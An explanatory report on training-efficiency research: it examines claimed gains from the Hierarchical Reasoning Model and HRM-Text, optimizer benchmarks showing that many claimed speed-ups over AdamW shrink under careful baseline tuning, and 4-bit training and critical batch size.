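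An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times. After each forward pass, the training software compares the model's answer with the correct one, adjusts the parameters and runs the model again from its current state. A small additional component learns when to stop.

With about 1,000 training tasks and no pretraining, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each come with a few worked examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. After training on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, HRM also solved 55% of a test set of them, while language models that reason in words solved none.

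### What caused the puzzle results

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, and then changed its components one at a time. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. Nobody had tuned the transformer, and it used less compute than HRM.

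The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one refinement of the first answer raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both had only one round at test time.

The training set also makes HRM look more data-efficient than it is. It included the worked examples from the 400 test tasks, though not the test answers. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it on those tasks alone, compared with 41% with the full training set. The model receives each puzzle with an identification number and can't attempt a puzzle whose number it hasn't trained on. It therefore learns a particular set of puzzles from few examples, which is a narrower achievement than learning to reason from few examples.

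In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) removed the hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network that alternately updates its internal state and a draft answer. With 5 million parameters, it solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus. Using two networks instead lowered this to 82.4%.

Bringing back HRM's shortened backward pass lowered TRM's accuracy on this task by about 31 points, to 56.5%, close to HRM's own result. The shortcut saves arithmetic and memory, and HRM's designers had justified it with a theorem about networks whose state has stopped changing. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM makes only a few updates before it applies the shortcut, so its state is probably still changing.

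Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, also consider the two-module split secondary. They raised HRM's Sudoku score from 54.5% to 96.9% with several additions, including a vote among multiple predictions.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, September 2026) compared HRM with four other networks on Sudoku. The two that did not refine their answers repeatedly finished with more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. The looped models improved steadily over 16 rounds. One with a single state and no hierarchy solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

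The same study tested whether the slow module plans and the fast one carries out the details. On Sudoku, freezing the slow state early cut cell accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. On mazes, the fast state held the route as it developed. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced it with the fast state from another maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points. The modules therefore have no fixed roles across tasks.

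All of these analyses credit repeated refinement for HRM's results and find little benefit from the hierarchy. But they cover only puzzles, and a design could behave differently on language.

### From puzzles to text

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one billion parameters, split between a fast and a slow module of 16 layers each. The fast module runs three times and the slow one once, and then the sequence repeats. Each of these eight runs uses half the parameters, so a forward pass takes four times as much arithmetic as running each module once.

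The backward pass covers the last two runs early in training and the last five later. Longer backward passes occasionally produced very large gradients, which destabilised training. The team also rescales each module's output to stop its values from growing over repeated runs.

The compute, time and cost figures are consistent with each other. At the final setting, training takes 18 FLOP per parameter per token, three times the usual six. For a billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, that is about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the reported 1.0 × 10²¹. The run took 46 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which costs $1,472 at $2 per chip-hour. Each chip averaged about 380 trillion useful FLOP per second, a realistic rate for an H100.

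HRM-Text also differs from ordinary language models in three ways that do not depend on looping:

- **Data.** It trained on pairs of instructions and responses instead of raw web pages. The 60 billion tokens came from 40 billion unique ones.
- **Objective.** The loss counts only the tokens of the response. An ordinary model also spends training effort on predicting the question.
- **Prefix mask.** Tokens in the instruction can attend to later tokens in the instruction as well as earlier ones. If a question follows a long passage, the model can process the passage with the question already in view.

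### Separating the ingredients

Wang and colleagues added the objective, the mask and the HRM design step by step, keeping compute and data the same. The table gives each version's scores on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school word problems) and DROP (reading passages that require counting or arithmetic). "Ordinary" attention means that each token attends only to earlier tokens.

| 1B model | Loss counts | Attention | MMLU | GSM8K | DROP |
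|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All tokens | Ordinary | 40.6 | 48.4 | 38.2 |
| Transformer | Response only | Ordinary | 47.7 | 69.8 | 54.2 |
| Transformer | Response only | Prefix mask | 53.2 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| HRM | All tokens | Ordinary | 43.7 | 66.2 | 42.7 |
| HRM | Response only | Ordinary | 50.6 | 79.9 | 62.4 |
| HRM | Response only | Prefix mask | 60.7 | 84.5 | 82.2 |

The MMLU score rises by 20.2 points from the first row to the last. The objective contributes 7.2, the prefix mask 5.4 and the HRM design 7.6, but these contributions depend on the order in which the changes are made. With the ordinary objective and mask, switching to HRM adds only 3.1 points on MMLU, but 17.8 on GSM8K.

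Looping also accounts for only part of the 7.6 points, because a one-billion-parameter transformer is a poor use of this much compute. It does a third as much arithmetic per token as HRM, so it had to process 170 billion tokens to use the same compute, repeating each unique token more than four times on average. The team also trained three-billion-parameter transformers on 60 billion tokens, which takes about the same compute, and one of them scored 56.7 on MMLU and 75.7 on GSM8K. HRM still leads that model by 4.1 points on MMLU and 8.9 on GSM8K, which are a fifth and a quarter of the total rises on those benchmarks.

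A smaller HRM in the same study gives a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. With 0.6 billion parameters and 0.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, it scored 78.4 on GSM8K and 78.1 on DROP. The three-billion-parameter transformer scored 75.7 and 77.0 with 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The transformer was ahead by 0.6 and 1.6 points on two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. So the smaller HRM did about as well with about half the compute, a gain of roughly two times.

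That estimate comes from single runs by HRM's developers, who don't describe tuning the learning rate separately for the transformers. Better transformer settings could considerably shrink a twofold gain.

Schwethelm's team and Sapient tested different things, so the twofold gain does not necessarily contradict Schwethelm's finding that looping wastes compute. Schwethelm's team trained on web text and measured loss, while Sapient trained on instructions with responses and compared test scores. HRM's advantage extends beyond questions that take several steps. The one-billion-parameter HRM leads the larger transformer by 12.4 points on HellaSwag, more than on GSM8K or DROP. The kind of loop also matters. In Sapient's comparison, an ordinary looped transformer scored 76.2 on DROP, slightly below the larger transformer's 77.0 and well below HRM's 82.2, so plain looping saved no compute on this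 test either.

The two-module split may also be more useful for language than for puzzles. Each run of a module uses half the parameters, so HRM needs half the arithmetic of a single shared network with the same total size and number of steps. At 0.6 billion parameters, a TRM-style model needed about twice HRM's compute for similar scores. At one billion parameters, the TRM-style model took fewer steps to match HRM's compute, and its training became unstable.

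### What the 96- to 432-fold ratio compares

The headline ratio comes from a separate comparison with models that other organisations trained on different data. The table shows five of them and adds training compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOP, and scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. It leaves out Huginn, an earlier looped model that scored lower than these five on all four tests. The second row is the ordinary one-billion-parameter transformer that Sapient trained with the same data, objective and mask as HRM-Text.

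| Model | Compute | MMLU | GSM8K | DROP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 1 | 60.7 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 56.2 |
| Sapient's 1B transformer | 1 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 59.6 | 38.4 | 60.1 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 162 | 58.0 | 77.7 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 252 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 40.0 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 259 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 49.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 432 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 30.8 | 34.2 |

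Sapient's ordinary transformer beats all five outside models on DROP and MATH and comes within four points of the best on GSM8K, so on those tests Sapient could have claimed nearly the same saving without a new architecture. Even its plainest transformer, with the ordinary objective and mask, scored 48.4 on GSM8K and 35.4 on MATH, well above Gemma 3 4B. It was trained with 1/96 of Gemma's compute, and its main advantage was its training data.

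The ratio is also not a compute-equivalent gain, because the models do not perform equally well. Three of the five score higher than HRM-Text on MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge. Wang and colleagues note that such knowledge is more sensitive to model size and the breadth of the data.

#### Where the training data came from

About 139 billion of the 176.5 billion tokens in Sapient's initial collection came from general instruction sets, mainly FLAN and Tasksource. Both are large compilations of existing language tasks, and FLAN presents its tasks as instructions with answers. Most of the other sources were mathematical problems with solutions or synthetic text, such as rewritten Wikipedia articles.

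Other language models, often much larger, generated part of this material. For two of the datasets, Sapient removed long chains of reasoning that such models had produced and kept the final answers. As with distillation, the reported 10²¹ FLOP excludes the compute used to train those models and generate their text. A small laboratory can reasonably ignore that compute, since the datasets are free to download.

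The mixture also resembles the tests. It includes AMPS, a collection of practice problems released together with the MATH test. FLAN and Tasksource may include the official training questions of BoolQ, DROP and other tests in the comparison, but the HRM-Text paper does not list their individual tasks. Although using official training questions is legitimate, a model may then have practised the exact type of question in the test, which makes a comparison with more general models less informative.

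#### The contamination test

Wang and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data. They searched the data for runs of 13 or 20 tokens that matched a test question, then sorted the questions into four overlapping groups, from those with the least matching text to those with the most. They judged that a score had been raised by leakage only if the results in all four groups differed significantly from the average.

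Only DROP met this criterion, and only for runs of 13 tokens. Of its 9,536 questions, 2,960 (31%) had at least 80% of their text in the training data. The model scored 85.5 on those and 81.1 on the clean questions. Leakage probably added about one point to the overall score of 82.3. The clean score is still well above Olmo 3's 71.5.

Leaked copies of DROP therefore can't explain HRM-Text's lead on that test. For other tests the evidence is weaker, because the method required an effect in all four groups. If only a few questions had leaked, the heavily matched group would be too small to show a significant difference. The method also misses reworded questions and practice on new questions of the same type.

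#### What the other models spent their compute on

The outside models are general-purpose, so their developers also spent compute on abilities that these tests do not measure. According to *HRM-Text-1B*, Sapient Intelligence's page for the released model, the model trained on no code datasets, works mainly in English and reads at most 4,096 tokens at a time. It needs further training before it can serve as a chat assistant, and it does noticeably worse when the prompt contains no worked examples.

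Some of the outside models were also trained for far longer than makes the best use of training compute. Qwen3.5 2B processed 36 trillion tokens, or 18,000 per parameter, compared with 60 per parameter for HRM-Text. Such long training is meant to produce a model that needs little compute to run. HRM-Text partly gives up that advantage because its repeated passes mean that generating each token takes about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with four billion parameters. The 432-fold ratio to Qwen3.5 2B therefore partly reflects different priorities.

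Sapient's claim of 100 to 900 times fewer training tokens mixes two ways of counting. Sapient divides the total tokens the other models processed by HRM-Text's 40 billion unique tokens. HRM-Text processed 60 billion tokens in total, and dividing by that number gives 67 to 600 times fewer.

### The case for HRM-Text

The matched comparisons still favour HRM's architecture. At one billion parameters, HRM beat the ordinary transformer on nearly every test under each combination of objective and mask. It also beat a larger transformer with the same compute, and this lead is harder to dismiss because it does not come from different data. A twofold gain would be larger than the gain from any single component that Gundlach and colleagues tested in small transformers.

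Wang and colleagues present the model as proof that cheap pretraining can work, and explicitly not as the best possible language model. They have good evidence for the narrower claim, because they trained the model from scratch for under $1,500 and it does well on several standard tests. A university group could afford such experiments. They also released the code, the parameters and the data recipe. Sapient Intelligence adds that, in early outside experiments, training on about a billion tokens of code raised the model's coding scores from low single digits to around 40 to 50, so coding ability may be inexpensive to add.

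The largest HRM tested has one billion parameters, and the largest transformer has three billion. Sapient leaves larger models to future work and reports no fitted scaling law, so the twofold gain could grow, shrink or disappear in a larger run. One reason for caution is that the TRM-style model trained stably at 0.6 billion parameters but became unstable at one billion.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the pretraining run, though one would be affordable. Ten runs of the same size would be enough to tune a three-billion-parameter transformer on the same data and repeat the comparison, and at Sapient's prices they would cost about $15,000.

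## New optimizers, and what happened when the baseline was tuned

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and a better one can speed up training without changing the architecture. Developers of new optimizers often claim that their methods need half as many tokens as AdamW, the usual choice. When other researchers tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals, most of these gains disappeared, and the best remaining speed-ups were between 1.1 and 1.4 times.

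### From gradients to parameter changes

The simplest optimizer subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each parameter:

θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ is a parameter, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training is slow if η is too small, but if it is too large, the parameters overshoot and the loss may rise. Ranganath (2026) explains in *Navigating LLM Valley* that one learning rate rarely suits a whole language model, because gradients differ greatly in size between its parts.

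AdamW deals with this by keeping two running averages for every parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηm/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one parameter's gradient is always 0.001 and another's is always 10. In both cases m/√v is about 1, so both parameters move by about η per step. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. The factor (1 − ηλ) is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

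AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most of them belong to matrices. Muon works on a whole matrix W at once. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from Nvidia, give its steps for a gradient matrix G:

1. Update a running average of the gradient, M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G.
2. Divide M by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and call the result X.
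3. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a, b and c are chosen constants, and repeat this several times.
4. Rescale the result so that the parameters change by about as much as they would with AdamW.
5. Apply weight decay to W, then subtract η times the rescaled matrix.

Step 3 evens out the update. Any matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength, and a few strong patterns often dominate a gradient. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, the repeated formula brings all three close to 1, so the model also learns from the weaker patterns. Developers usually keep AdamW for the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back.

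SOAP, another matrix-based method, tracks how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together. It rotates the gradient to remove most of these correlations, applies an Adam-style update and rotates the result back. SOAP uses considerably more memory than AdamW.

### Retesting the claimed speed-ups

Researchers suspected weak baselines well before Muon. In *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?* (2020), Xiong, Liu and colleagues compared seven optimizers on a range of tasks and found that none was clearly best. They warned that some reported improvements may come from poor tuning of the older methods.

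A year later, *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) examined LARS and LAMB, two optimizers designed for very large batches. LARS held the speed record for training a standard image classifier. With careful tuning, Nesterov momentum, a much older method, reached the same median accuracy of 75.97% in the same 2,512 steps. LAMB's developers had claimed that Adam could not keep up in batches of more than 16,384 examples, but Nado's team got better results from Adam at 65,536. Part of LARS's success came from small details in its training code, such as leaving certain parameters out of regularisation, which helped Nesterov momentum just as much.

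Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on language models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They list ten published speed-up claims, eight of which are twofold. Several of these claims came from comparisons that took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. When Wen's team changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a model of 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. An optimizer no better than a tuned AdamW could therefore have appeared to double the speed.

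The main experiments used models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text (20 tokens per parameter). The team tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. After doing this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale.

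A full search for the best settings would have taken too much compute at 1.2 billion parameters, so the researchers predicted them from the smaller runs. They checked this prediction with a full search only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

The retest figures below compare how many training tokens AdamW and the new optimizer need to reach the same loss.

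| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Retest, up to 520 million parameters | Retest, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not tested |
| MARS | 2 | under 1.2 | not tested |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| SOAP | 1.4 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 | about 1.1 |
| DION | 3 | not tested | not tested |

SOAP's claimed speed-up was closest to the retest result, and its developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. When the text was properly shuffled, AdamW worked best at a much higher learning rate, and Sophia's advantage disappeared.

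The gain at 1.2 billion parameters did not lead to better test scores. After training on 193 billion tokens, the Muon model averaged 66.98 on ten tests, and the AdamW model averaged 67.15. The team's fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the compute-optimal amount of text.

Using identical settings for every optimizer does not make a comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, a simpler relative of AdamW, and about 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimizers before training ends is also misleading, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss then falls by an amount that depends on the optimizer. In Wen's runs the loss curves sometimes crossed several times during this phase, so the optimizer with the lowest loss halfway through training did not always have the lowest loss at the end.

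### A second benchmark with a different ranking

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) also compared eleven methods, training about 2,900 models, but ranked them differently. In its largest comparison, at 720 million parameters, MARS and AdEMAMix did best, well ahead of Muon and SOAP. AdEMAMix is a version of AdamW with a second, slower running average of the gradient.

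Wen and colleagues think batch size explains much of the disagreement. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of roughly 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Smaller batches produce noisier gradients, which favors methods that do more averaging.

That can't explain the result at 720 million parameters, where Semenov's batches held a million tokens. For that result, Wen's team points to Semenov's learning rates, which were 0.001 to 0.002. In the team's own runs at 520 million parameters, the best values were generally 0.004 to 0.008. This is one side's account, and settling the dispute would require rerunning Semenov's largest comparison with higher learning rates.

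The two teams agree that the baseline matters. Semenov and colleagues first compared SOAP and AdamW on a 583-million-parameter model with settings close to those in SOAP's original paper, and AdamW did worse. They then raised the weight decay to 0.1, decayed the learning rate to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, and removed an extra term from the loss. After these changes, AdamW did better than SOAP.

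### Does Muon's advantage shrink in larger models?

The speed-up Wen measured fell from 1.4 to 1.1, which suggests that matrix-based optimizers would be of little use at frontier scale. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the decline comes from how researchers choose settings for models too large to tune directly. Their paper, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, responds to an earlier version of Wen's study.

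Qiu's team worked out separate scaling rules for each optimizer. For Muon, the learning rate for most matrices should stay the same as layers get wider, but weight decay should be inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon and SOAP kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times over a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team used a rule suited to AdamW for Muon, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

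Wen's procedure may have had this problem. The team retuned AdamW's weight decay as models grew, but for Muon they retuned only the learning rate, because a single weight decay had come within 0.0064 of the best loss in all the early tests. By Qiu's estimate, a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute, so a loss difference of 0.0064 corresponds to about 4% of compute. That is a large part of a 10% gain, and the error could grow at 1.2 billion parameters, where nobody searched for Muon's best settings.

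Some of the original team have since found a larger gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaces weight decay with a method called Hyperball. In a transformer, multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant often has almost no effect on the output, because a later step rescales the numbers. The output depends on the relative sizes of the entries, and weight decay affects how quickly these change. Hyperball fixes the overall size of each matrix and of each update, so the learning rate directly controls how quickly the relative sizes change.

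Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters was 1.2 to 1.3 times with Hyperball, compared with about 1.1 times with ordinary weight decay. In one run at 8 billion parameters, the loss ended 0.04 below AdamW's, but the team chose the settings of both runs by hand. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes Hyperball's behaviour to a higher effective learning rate early in training. If that is right, a better learning-rate schedule might give ordinary optimizers some of the benefit.

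Qiu's result makes it plausible that the gain holds steady at about 1.4 times for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but it doesn't support the original twofold claim. Neither team tuned models anywhere near frontier size.

### Evidence from large models

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the large models trained with Muon include DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss. Microsoft also used Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. These runs show that Muon is stable at scale and that well-funded developers consider it worthwhile. Measuring how much compute it saves would require training a second model of the same size with AdamW.

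Khona and colleagues did train such pairs, at about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1/70 of Beam's pretraining compute. For a model with 30 billion total parameters (3 billion active) trained on 3 trillion tokens, Muon scored 73.7 on the knowledge test MMLU and AdamW scored 73.4. Their average scores on coding tests were practically equal, and Muon led in mathematics by 82.5 to 79.7. For a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, Muon led in coding by 63.5 to 59.0, but AdamW led in mathematics by 84.0 to 80.8.

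The second pair of runs differed in more than the optimizer. The Muon run used batches twice as large and built up to them gradually, which the AdamW run did not. The team also matched the typical size of the two optimizers' updates instead of tuning a learning rate for each, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon. The comparison could therefore favour either optimizer.

Muon may reduce elapsed training time more by working well with large batches than by needing fewer tokens. Khona's team found that Muon and SOAP trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Larger batches let a developer divide each step among more chips.

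Step 3 also takes time. For a square matrix of width n, one round needs about 6n³ FLOP, so five rounds need 30n³. The forward and backward passes through the same matrix need 6n² FLOP for each token, or 6n²B for a batch of B tokens. Step 3 therefore adds 5n/B of the usual arithmetic. For a width of 4,096, this is about 2% with a batch of a million tokens, but 128% with a batch of 16,000.

Muon can outperform AdamW when both train on equal data, yet fall behind when both train for equal time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares the two on small language and image models. Muon had the lower loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data, but its update took over half the training time, and AdamW was ahead on language when compared by measured time. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) instead bases its case for Muon on an earlier finding that it is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW.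 *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers image-generation models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon led at every size after equal numbers of steps, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner. Better software can reduce Muon's overhead to under 10%, according to work that Wen's team cites.

The advantage of a lower pretraining loss may not last through later training either. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, once pretraining had used enough data, AdamW models did better than Muon models after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). In larger models, this reversal happened at fewer tokens per parameter. Developers who train on far more data than is compute-optimal, as Reflection AI did with Beam, may therefore benefit less from Muon than its pretraining loss suggests.

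### The same problem in architecture comparisons

If one poorly chosen learning rate can halve AdamW's speed, it can also make a new architecture seem to train twice as fast as the transformer it replaces. Using the same settings for both designs does not prevent this.

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compares ordinary Muon with a version whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. When both used the same settings, the new version appeared to save compute by a factor of 1.52. But the product of learning rate and weight decay was too high for both, by a factor of about four for the new version and five for ordinary Muon. After Xin tuned both, the saving fell to a factor of 1.03. The remaining advantage grew somewhat with model size, but the largest model had only 15 million active parameters, and most results came from single runs.

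Sapient Intelligence's HRM-Text appeared to have a twofold gain over a larger transformer, but tuning could produce a gain of that size. The evidence for Olmo Hybrid is stronger because it used nearly the same settings as the transformer Olmo 3, so any mismatch between settings and model is more likely to have hurt the hybrid than the baseline.

If a poorly tuned baseline accounted for a factor of two, a claimed tenfold speed-up would still be fivefold. The correction matters most for speed-ups of about twofold or less, which include nearly all the credible gains from new architectures since the transformer. A fair test gives both designs the same tuning effort, as the AlgoPerf benchmark does for optimizers, and compares them at the end of training.

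### Training without backpropagation

More radical proposals replace backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in the backward pass. The backward pass takes four of the six FLOP per parameter per token, so removing it could reduce arithmetic by at most a factor of three if the model still learned as much from each token. Backpropagation also requires memory for intermediate results, and it has to compute gradients one layer at a time, from last to first. None of the three best-known alternatives appears to have matched it in pretraining a language model with billions of parameters.

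Geoffrey Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. The network processes a real example and a false one, such as an image with the wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own parameters to respond strongly to the real example and weakly to the false one. This saves memory because a layer can discard its intermediate results once it has updated its parameters. It does not save arithmetic, since each pass takes two FLOP per parameter to run and two more to calculate the update, so the two passes together take eight. Hinton got results close to those of backpropagation on handwritten digits, but somewhat worse ones on small colour photographs.

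In predictive coding, which comes from neuroscience, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer. The network adjusts its activities over several rounds to reduce the prediction errors, then changes its parameters using only local information. All layers could in principle run in parallel, which might suit specialised chips, but on ordinary chips the repeated rounds add arithmetic. The method has matched backpropagation on small image tasks with networks of roughly five to seven layers, but deeper networks have been harder to train.

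Evolution strategies train a model without gradients. The software makes many copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, scores the copies, and moves the original towards the noise that scored best. Each trial needs only a forward pass, and the machines exchange little more than scores. In 2017 OpenAI used 1,440 processor cores to teach a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes. But on Atari games, the method needed roughly three to ten times as much data as a standard one.

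Each trial yields only one score, whereas a backward pass yields a slope for every parameter. Researchers have nevertheless used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with up to about 8 billion parameters on reasoning tasks, with results comparable to reinforcement learning. Those models had already learned language through backpropagation, so the random changes only had to adjust abilities that were largely in place.

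## Faster arithmetic, different chips and the limits of parallel training

Developers can shorten a training run without changing the architecture or the optimizer by making each chip work faster or by dividing the work among more chips. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises a current Nvidia chip's peak speed four- to sixfold, but it speeds up a whole training run by less. Adding chips helps less and less, because each training step has to wait for the one before it.

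### What 16, 8 and 4 bits can represent

Computers store decimal numbers in a form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, which sets the size, and the rest hold the digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit training format, covers sizes from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸ with two or three significant digits. A common 8-bit format has about one significant digit and a maximum of 448. The 4-bit format in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from Nvidia, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

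Most gradients are much smaller than 0.5, so rounding them directly would turn them into zeros. To prevent this, the software divides each small block of numbers by a shared scale factor and stores that factor separately. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, a block has 16 numbers, and dividing by the scale factor brings the largest to about 6.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. The scale factor is then 0.002, and an entry of 0.0033 becomes 1.65, rounds to 1.5 and decodes as 0.003. If the block also contained an outlier of 0.12, the scale factor would rise to 0.02, and the same entry would become 0.165 and round to zero. A competing format, MXFP4, is more exposed to this problem because its blocks have 32 numbers. It also restricts scale factors to powers of two.

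A random Hadamard transform reduces the damage from outliers by spreading them across a block. In its simplest form, it turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4. The software applies a matching transform to the other matrix in the multiplication, so the product stays the same.

Rounding can also push gradients in one direction. A value of 2.3 always rounds to 2, and such errors build up over thousands of steps. Stochastic rounding instead rounds it up to 3 with 30% probability and down to 2 otherwise, so the average is 2.3.

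Some parts of the model still need numbers with more bits. In BF16, the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so an update of 0.001 to a parameter of 1 would be lost to rounding. Nvidia therefore keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. It also keeps attention's comparisons and about 15% of the other layers in higher precision.

### Loss and speed in low-precision runs

Training in 8-bit formats is now common. In DeepSeek's trial runs for DeepSeek-V3, the 8-bit loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss. Nvidia's report and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps with 4-bit numbers.

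| 4-bit run | Training tokens | Compared with | Final loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 8-bit | just above 1.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |

These gaps are small, but closing a gap of 1.5% would take about 30% more compute, by the rule of thumb from Qiu and colleagues (2% of loss for 40% of compute). Test scores fell less. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 62.62 for its 8-bit counterpart, though it was nearly three points behind on coding.

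Short trials predict these losses poorly. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. When they used 4-bit numbers in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 8-bit arithmetic has twice the peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. These are peak speeds for matrix multiplication alone. The paper is mainly about training methods, so it does not establish how much sooner a whole training run would finish.

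Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole run when only part of it gets faster. If the multiplications that a developer can move to 4 bits take 60% of a 16-bit run, making them six times faster speeds up the run by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/6), or 2. The gain over an 8-bit run is only 1.4, because that run would already be 1.43 times faster than the 16-bit one. This calculation leaves out the time saved by moving shorter numbers between chips and memory.

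### The critical batch size

Developers usually train on many chips at once by giving each chip part of a batch and then averaging the resulting gradients. The training steps still have to happen in order, because each step starts from the parameters the last one produced. With more chips, a developer can process larger batches or finish each step sooner.

A batch's gradient estimates the gradient over all the training text, much as a poll estimates an election result. Small batches give noisy estimates, so doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of steps needed. This benefit shrinks as batches grow, and doubling a very large batch mostly wastes arithmetic because the estimate is already accurate. The transition between the two happens around what is called the critical batch size.

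*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes the trade-off with this formula:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and E the number of examples (here, tokens) needed to reach a given loss. S_min is the fewest steps needed to reach that loss with very large batches, and E_min is the fewest examples needed with very small batches. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min.

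For example, a model might have an S_min of 100,000 steps and an E_min of one trillion tokens. If a run takes twice the minimum number of steps, the first bracket equals 1, so the second must also equal 1, and the run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. It therefore takes 200,000 steps and uses two trillion tokens, or 10 million tokens per batch, which is the critical size. The table compares this run with ones that use smaller and larger batches, assuming that the number of chips increases in proportion to batch size and every step takes three seconds.

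| Batch (tokens) | Chips, relative | Steps | Tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1.1 million | 1.1 trillion | 38 days |
| 10 million | 10 | 200,000 | 2 trillion | 6.9 days |
| 100 million | 100 | 110,000 | 11 trillion | 3.8 days |

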